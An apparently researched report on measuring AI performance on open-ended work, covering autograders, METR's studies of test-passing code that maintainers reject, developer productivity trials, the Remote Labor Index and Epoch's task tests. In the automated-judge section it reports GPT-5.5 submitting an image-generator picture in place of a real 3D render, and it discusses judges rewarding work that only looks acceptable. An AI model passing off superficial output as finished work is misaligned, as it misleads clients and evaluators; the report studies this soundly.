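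Developers can also write a rubric, a list of things that a good response should contain, and ask an automated judge to apply it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of doing this on four sets of answers that experts had already graded. A judge that worked from a single rubric had the lowest error. In several cases it was at least as accurate as human graders who weren't experts, for less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the criteria into separate parts made the grades worse, so listing enough small checks may not turn an open-ended task into a controlled one.

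Another substitute compares each response with a good existing answer. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract keywords from the reference answer, and rewarded responses that used the same keywords in the same order. Suppose the keywords for treating a sprained ankle are rest, ice, compression and elevation. A response that mentions ice, rest and elevation scores 2/4, because only two of those keywords can be matched in order. A response that advises keeping off the foot and putting something cold on it scores zero, although the advice is sound. To reduce this problem, they used three reference answers per request and took the best match. They also added small programs to check length and layout.

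On a model with 3 billion parameters, this method averaged 31.1 over five tests of open-ended responses, compared with 28.8 for training with a reward model and 28.3 for training with a judge and rubric. The gain is small, and some of the tests check whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit, which suits a method built from explicit checks. Reference answers are also least available for tasks where people disagree most about what a good answer is.

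### Whether the gains carry over

If training on mathematics made models better at everything, the lack of verifiers elsewhere would matter less. Earlier comparisons could not show whether it does, because they changed the tasks and the kind of reward at the same time. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, using three sets of 5,000 tasks: competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers, and ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. Some runs used rewards from a verifier and others used rewards from a reward model, with the training method otherwise the same.

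The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters. MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests code. In the other two tests, an automated judge compares the model's replies to open-ended requests with replies from older versions of GPT-4 and picks the better one.

| Training tasks | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
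| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training made little difference to scores for mathematics and code, but a large difference to scores for open-ended replies. For mathematics and code, training on chat requests with a reward model did about as well as training on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics. Scores for open-ended replies levelled off early when training used a verifier. Even another group's model, trained on 46 times as many web questions, did no better, scoring 30.3 and 65.0. With a reward model, the open-ended scores rose as the tasks became more open. Skill therefore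 carried over well from open-ended tasks to checkable ones, but less well in the other direction.

Training with the verifier may have improved open-ended replies partly because it taught a raw model to answer questions properly. Yin and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training it on chat requests with a reward model raised the score to 35.1.

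The experiment could not combine chat requests with a verifier, because chat requests have no reference answers. AI systems also supplied both the rewards and the open-ended scores, and a reward model and a judge may share biases that people don't have. With a second judge, from Google, the ranking stayed the same, but chat training's lead on AlpacaEval fell from 26–31 points to 10–13.

The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and all the models gave single replies without first reasoning at length, as current systems do. On the hardest competition problems, training with the verifier still did slightly better than chat training (14.3% against 11.7%), and that advantage could grow in the much longer training runs of the leading companies. The asymmetry is a reasonable hypothesis for systems like the one that proved the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody has tested it publicly.

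### An automated judge and a faked render

A developer who uses an automated judge to train AI on open-ended work relies on the judge to recognise good work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, tested such a judge on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in which people decide whether a client would accept an AI agent's work. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the judge as an agent that opens the AI's files and a professional's in the proper applications, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version.

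The researchers tuned the judge on four older systems, setting a single threshold so that it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, about 2.9 times the 6.25% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, about 2.3 times the human figure of 8.33%. It still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order.

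One project shows how such a judge could go wrong. A client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer normally builds a three-dimensional model of the room and uses software to render pictures from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its model of the room was a misshapen block with no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted it, because discovering the fake required opening the model and examining its geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that agents are still poor at operating this kind of software, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI worker it grades. The center presents the bathroom project as an illustration and does not report the judge's decision.

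This explanation convincingly accounts for the errors, but it doesn't fully explain why they grew. The older systems were no better at three-dimensional modelling, yet the judge accepted their work at about the right rate because the researchers had tuned it to do so. That tuning worked only while work that looked acceptable was acceptable about as often as before. Newer models probably improved the look of their work faster than its substance, so the same score no longer meant the work was as likely to be acceptable, a change like the one described for the sepsis model.

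The way the Center ran the newer models may have added to the problem. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, but it also meant that much of the work had satisfied one AI reviewer before it reached the AI judge, which is close to the situation Goodhart's law describes. The Center did not test how much of the overstatement came from this.

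A judge that ranks models well but exaggerates is still useful for choosing between two of them. It is more dangerous as a source of rewards, because training would push a model towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The faked render shows that a current model can already produce output of this kind.

### When a test can become training material

An accurate verifier also makes ability harder to measure. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon study, pointed out in METR's January 2026 note that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. If a test consists of small programming problems with clear instructions, a company can generate thousands of similar problems and train on them, even if the test questions never leak. The model then improves more on the test than on work with vague instructions and no automatic check.

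Such a test will overstate real ability unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones companies train on, and Kwa considers this hard to achieve. Companies have far more money to spend on realistic tasks than an evaluator does, and each improvement they make leaves another kind of test resembling what their models have trained on.

Kwa argues for this effect but doesn't estimate its size. METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot yet do, which could also bias its results in the other direction. Measuring the overstatement requires a program and a qualified person to grade the same work. Such cases are easiest to find in software, because code that passes its tests still has to satisfy the people who maintain it.

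## Software that passes its tests and is still not accepted, 2025 and 2026

Software projects usually keep their code in a shared *repository*. To fix a reported problem, called an issue, a developer submits a change as a *pull request*. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, then merge the change into the project, ask for revisions or reject it. Many projects also have automated tests, so researchers can grade the same change twice, once with the tests as a verifier and once by *holistic grading*, in which a qualified person decides whether to accept the whole change. Because both grades are for the same code, differences in length, subject or difficulty cannot explain a disagreement between them.

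### Eighteen issues and no finished work

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a comparison of this kind on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of JavaScript functions, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to an agent that ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It then checked the agent's code with the tests written by the developer who had fixed each issue. The agent could not see these tests.

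The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 submissions, each for a different issue. Four of the submissions had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to merge, and each had at least three of five kinds of problem.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
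| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Errors in formatting, style checks or data types | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor quality, such as long-winded or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any visible character, such as a family emoji that the computer stores as several codes. The agent's function did the same job as the human-written one, but it included unnecessary checks and new code for counting characters, which an existing function in the project already did. The agent's tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

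METR estimated that the submissions would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job, so the agent's work had some value. Both estimates were rough guesses by people who had not written the original fixes.

Some problems in the table involve explicit standards. METR had told the agent to run the project's style checks, yet 11 of the 15 submissions had errors in formatting, style or data types. A program can enforce those rules, so part of the gap reflects instructions that the agent did not carry out properly. The needlessly rewritten counting code better illustrates the difficulty with open-ended work, because no list of requirements would normally mention such a rewrite.

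In this small study, only four submissions that passed the tests received a full review. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects are large and strict, and a smaller one might have merged some of the work. METR used a basic scaffold and thought that better tools, or instructions tailored to each project, could narrow the gap.

### What maintainers would merge

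METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had screened for unfair tests. The submissions covered 95 issues from three projects and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

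METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. This correction assumes that the rejected human fixes were acceptable and failed only because of who happened to review them, and that the same happens to acceptable AI work equally often.

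Even after this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the submissions that passed. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

The low figure for human work shows how noisy holistic grading is. Maintainers disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions about a third of the time, but they rated 85% of the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. Such details do not explain the gap for AI submissions, because their scores again fell by about half when METR repeated the analysis with the four-fifths mark as the standard.

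Some rejected submissions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the issue at all, so the tests had missed a plain error. The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainers' review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the failures shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models of the time.

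METR made some choices that favoured the agents. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and it removed leftover debugging files from the submissions. Another choice could have hurt the agents, because METR counted any submission that failed the automated tests as a rejection. However, a check on 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The comparison with people is less fair, because human developers normally revise a change after reading the maintainers' comments, whereas the agents had one attempt and no comments. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, and expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. This difference weakens any claim about the limits of the models. It does less to defend the benchmark score, which also comes from a single attempt and counts as finished a good deal of work that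 a reviewer would have to send back.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects it reversed. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* points out that the data stop just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump in quality.

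### Writing the maintainers' standard down

If maintainers can explain why they reject code, some of their judgement can go into a specification. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers" that a maintainer would insist on. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero, and all other submissions receive a weighted score.

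Tests check some of the criteria, and an AI judge checks others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Cognition also runs the tests the agent wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault.

One task was to write a function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program issues a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Testing the program's current behavior will not reveal this problem, but a maintainer has to consider it because other people will change the code later.

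In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That implies roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so models could often meet a maintainer's standard on easier tasks. The scores are a poor guide to how much ordinary AI-written code is fit to merge, because Cognition chose the tasks to be hard and sells a product in this market. They also describe mid-2026 models on the first version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, and that version 1.1 scores a run as zero if the agent looked up a solution online.

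FrontierCode suggests that a fair part of holistic judgement can be written as a rubric, though doing so for 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours of skilled work. The result is also a program that can grade code, so Kwa's warning applies to it. Companies can build similar rubrics and train models on them, which would make the benchmark less reliable but could improve the code those models write.

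### How METR estimates a time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on time horizons, and METR's come from tasks that a program grades. To estimate them, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 software and research tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of the successful attempts became the length of the task. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

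p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's time horizon.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50% for any β. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon at 50%. In the data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

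The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the figures with more tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

An agent with a one-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do whatever an employee does in an hour. One issue from METR's code required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outside contractor more than an hour and a half. AI models failed it in all 30 attempts. They knew the project's tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

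METR applied the same formula to its merge study, using SWE-bench's time estimates. The table lists each model's 50% horizon, first with success judged by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
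| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the method has to extrapolate. METR trusts the overall difference in level but not the trend. Its estimate of the difference between the two doubling times ranges from 158 months in one direction to two months in the other, which is too wide to show which doubling time is longer.

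### Messy tasks that a program still grades

Two contractors and a researcher produced Kwa and colleagues' messiness scores by marking which of the 16 factors applied to each of the longer tasks. Some factors have little to do with specification, such as whether a task involves an opponent or whether an early mistake is likely to do permanent damage.

Two of the factors come closer to describing an open-ended task. One applies when the instructions leave out part of the scoring, so the agent has to guess how to balance competing aims. The other applies when a result could meet every stated condition and still be useless. The paper's example is a small AI model that reaches the required accuracy but takes a minute to produce each token.

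Task messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not. Agents still improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, which is evidence against the view that progress has been confined to tidy problems. But the messy tasks in the sample were scored automatically, so the result is weak evidence of how fast agents are approaching a standard that only a maintainer can apply.

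The agents could recover from a mistake once something drew their attention to it, but they seldom looked for mistakes themselves. When a task included a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, they usually guessed the commands first and opened the guide only after an error message. They did particularly badly when they had to work out a hidden function and each query was costly. Of the 32 failed attempts by o1 that the researchers examined, half ended because it gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it.

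### Experienced developers who became slower

AI-written code may not save time if it needs repair. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers worked on large projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each listed the tasks first, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any changes that reviewers asked for, so the work had to meet the projects' usual standards.

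The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a saving, which economists put at 39% and machine learning researchers at 38%.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found some support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help. They already knew their projects thoroughly, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of it. The developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, the kind of missing context that Majumdar's δᵣ describes. The trial was too small to test any of these explanations separately.

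In an earlier experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues cite, developers who had to write a basic web server that would pass a set of visible tests finished 56% faster with AI. That task was close to a controlled domain, so the contrast with Becker and colleagues' result fits the view that AI helps most in such domains. However, the people, the tools and the developers' knowledge of the code also differed, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

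### What changed in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

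METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people choosier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% under several assumptions about the missing tasks and people. Its author deliberately leaned towards high values to see how much those missing tasks and people could affect the result.

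The slowdown of early 2025 therefore no longer describes current tools, and METR says that developers are probably faster with AI now. The finding about self-assessment is less dated. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have read from a table.

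The respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in the first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both findings could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR found public examples of work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

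## Commissioned and office work judged by people, 2025 and 2026

Most paid computer work has no tests or maintainers to check it. A client who orders an animation or a floor plan looks at the result and accepts it or sends it back. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark around that decision, using freelance projects, and Epoch AI built another from its own staff's work.

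### Freelance projects with a client's brief

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files, and what the freelancer delivered. The projects cover 23 categories, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

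An AI agent receives the brief and the files and tries to complete the whole project. Three people then independently compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They therefore had evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole, which took about 11 minutes per evaluation on average.

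Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading is reliable, because almost all the projects failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes harder to dismiss.

The index also has no independent human score. It uses the freelancer's own work as the standard, so people score 100% by construction, and nobody gave the same briefs to a second freelancer. A second freelancer would probably score well below 100%, since maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human fixes that their projects had already merged. A low automation rate therefore shows that agents seldom produce acceptable work on these projects, but not how far they trail a typical professional given the same brief.

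Missing information should matter less in these projects than in an ordinary office, because the freelancers supplied the briefs and files themselves and reviewers asked them about anything unclear or missing. In Majumdar's terms, the researchers tried to bring δᵣ, the missing context that someone could supply, close to zero. The projects are open-ended mainly because nobody has listed everything that makes a ring or an advertisement good enough to pay for.

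### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best of six agents was Manus, a general-purpose agent, which completed six projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six were also cheap jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the $143,991 available.

By July 2026 the best rate was more than six times as high. The Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The previous best was 4.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Some early coverage gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5. For example, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) quoted 16.1% from the July update. The current 15.8% is 38 of the 240 projects. No whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1%, so the first calculation probably left a few out. The difference is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about five percentage points in either direction.

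The Center changed the set-up as well as the models. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding agents, and added a tool that lets a model look at the screen, click and type. Each model had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor where the work needed one. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The Center chose limits that few projects would reach.

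The Center also added a second agent to review work and send it back, because agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely examine it critically. METR saw the same weakness in coding agents. This arrangement is called a worker-critic loop, and the Center did not say how much it improved results.

As a result, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better equipment. Rerunning an older model with the new equipment would separate the two effects, but the July update does not include such a test. The three newer models are easier to compare because they all had the desktop and the critic. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. It had three times the budget, but its higher prices offset some of that advantage. A good part of the improvement therefore seems to come from the models.

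Work that failed in July often came much closer to being acceptable than before. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, a long oval with pointed ends, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The Center thought Fable 5's ring was far better than anything from earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. In another project, a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models produced smoother movement that matched the voice-over better. Neither Fable 5's ring nor its advertisement would have been acceptable as finished work.

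Since then, Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 15.8% is therefore a result for mid-2026 models, and it would soon be out of date if progress continued at the pace of the preceding eight months.

### Longer projects are not harder for AI

METR calculates its time horizons on the assumption that agents fail more often on longer tasks. The Center didn't find this pattern in the freelance projects. Agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the professional longer.

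In the formula that Kwa and colleagues used, a level line means that β is close to zero, and the horizon h then has no useful meaning. A model that completes 16% of short projects and 16% of long ones doesn't reach 50% at any length. The Center decided to keep reporting the automation rate instead.

Its explanation is that the kind of work matters more than the amount. Current models cannot reliably transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, though a skilled person may do either quickly. Yet they need only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

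Project length does not seem to explain the agents' low scores on the Remote Labor Index, so this result removes one rival explanation. The evidence is thin, however, because even Fable 5 had only 38 successes to divide among the groups of projects, and the freelancers reported their own working times. Long and short projects may also differ in type, so an effect of length within one type, such as animation, could disappear when all projects are combined.

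### Epoch's staff hand over their own tasks

In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents several tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then built a larger set, the Epoch Automation Reports.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task without human help.

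Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, satisfying an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to a member of staff. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had made it, and the items the models satisfied may have been the easy ones.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what was important. In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graph too crowded with information to communicate much. An Epoch designer with the same assignment drew a clean, simple chart. In research design, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.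 GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget is an example. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

This is fairly direct evidence that the difference between controlled and open work persists in the leading models, because the same models attempted both kinds of task for the same employer, with the same background and equipment. But there were only 11 tasks, and the well-defined ones were mostly coding and data analysis. AI companies train models heavily on both, so the contrast may partly reflect this training.

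In the same month, Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra on Slay the Spire, a strategy game with fixed rules. The model won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. On the hardest setting it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players, so a task can be hard even when success is clearly defined.

Epoch removed one task from the set, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably in a single attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test informative, but it also hides progress, because the average then covers only work that AI still cannot do.

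In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which held the top places on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index. The models that led on benchmarks therefore still fell short of what one small institute expected of its staff. They may still have improved a good deal since October, because a pass mark doesn't show progress below it.

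### Office tests with higher scores

AI does much better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in nine sectors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, the model has to act as a police firearms coordinator and write a formal report to the chief of police on buying new duty rifles. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed GDPval in October 2025 and described AI as already near human parity on such tasks, at a time when the best agent was completing 2.5% of the freelance projects.

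Both results can be right, because the tests sample different work. GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, and language models do best with text. The freelance projects involve far more 3D models, video, sound and architectural drawings, and each project has to be complete and usable.

APEX-Agents also consists mostly of tasks answered in text, about 90% according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). An agent can therefore do well without producing a drawing or a video that a client would have to open. Professionals created the tasks for three roles: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. The agent works among many files and applications, some of them irrelevant, and is graded against a rubric.

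Agents' Last Exam covers more kinds of work, but its tasks have outcomes that a program can verify. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Only four tasks separate the first and last of these, so the order means little. The 16% in the July freelance results came from older models on different tasks, so nobody can attribute the difference to the verifier. The leading models still fail more than half of these professional tasks even though the success conditions are explicit.

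Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, fault both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that anyone who wants to follow the best models should test them in the fields where they will matter most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. That is a sensible way to follow those models, but it would reveal less about ordinary office work, where much of the missing context and unwritten preference lies.

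Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch, raise the more basic objection that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation, though they expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with economic usefulness. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written the request. In most jobs that preparation is part of the work, as are negotiating with colleagues, remembering what a client disliked last year, and noticing that a project is no longer worth finishing.

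The objection also applies to the Remote Labor Index, even though its clients were real. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people on the kinds of work they left out.

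But in a self-contained test, the agent cannot ask the client a question or show them a draft, as a freelancer normally can. Mollick's experience with the literature course suggests that a few comments can fix a lot. The automation rate is thus a poor guide to how useful an agent is under supervision, and may underestimate it considerably.

### Ten requirements at once

A client's decision depends on many things at once, which keeps acceptance rates low. If an agent meets each of a project's n requirements independently with probability p, and the client insists on all of them, the chance of acceptance is pⁿ.

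| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

An agent that meets 65% of requirements will almost never deliver an acceptable project if the project has ten of them. This fits what Epoch found, as models satisfied about two-thirds of the rubric items but completed nothing to the employee standard.

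The formula also produces sudden rises. With ten requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 65% to 75% adds 4 percentage points to the acceptance rate, while raising it from 88% to 98% adds 54. If every freelance project had ten independent requirements, an automation rate of 2.5% would correspond to a 69% chance of meeting each one, and a rate of 15.8% to an 83% chance. A sixfold rise in accepted work could therefore come from a much smaller improvement on each requirement. The October 2025 data show some sign of this. The six agents each completed between two and six projects, but when graders compared the agents' work directly, newer models generally did better than older ones.

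A critic can have a large effect for the same reason. Suppose an agent meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time, and a critic catches half of the faults, which the agent then repairs. The chance of meeting each requirement rises to 82.5%, and the acceptance rate rises from 1% to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the worker-critic loop could account for a substantial share of the July improvement even if the critic missed many faults.

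Real requirements are not independent, so the acceptance rate can be higher or lower than independence would predict. Some failures share a cause, which raises it. If an agent cannot open the client's file in 35% of projects and fails every requirement there, but meets every requirement elsewhere, its average score and its acceptance rate are both 65%. The same average score can go with an acceptance rate of 1% or 65%, depending on whether the failures are spread across projects or concentrated in some of them.

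Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on Agents' Last Exam probably cluster in particular tasks. The model has a pass rate of 45.9% and a separate score, which appears to include partial credit, of 77.4%. If each task had three independent requirements and the model met each one 77.4% of the time, it would pass about 46% of tasks (0.774³). Professional tasks usually have more than three requirements, so independent failures would produce a lower pass rate.

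Uneven difficulty lowers acceptance instead. If an agent always meets nine requirements but meets the tenth only 5% of the time, its average is 90.5%. The formula predicts 37% acceptance, but the true rate is 5%, and it can rise only if the agent improves on the tenth requirement. Requirements can also conflict, as in the crowded Epoch graph, where adding information to satisfy one aim made the result worse at another.

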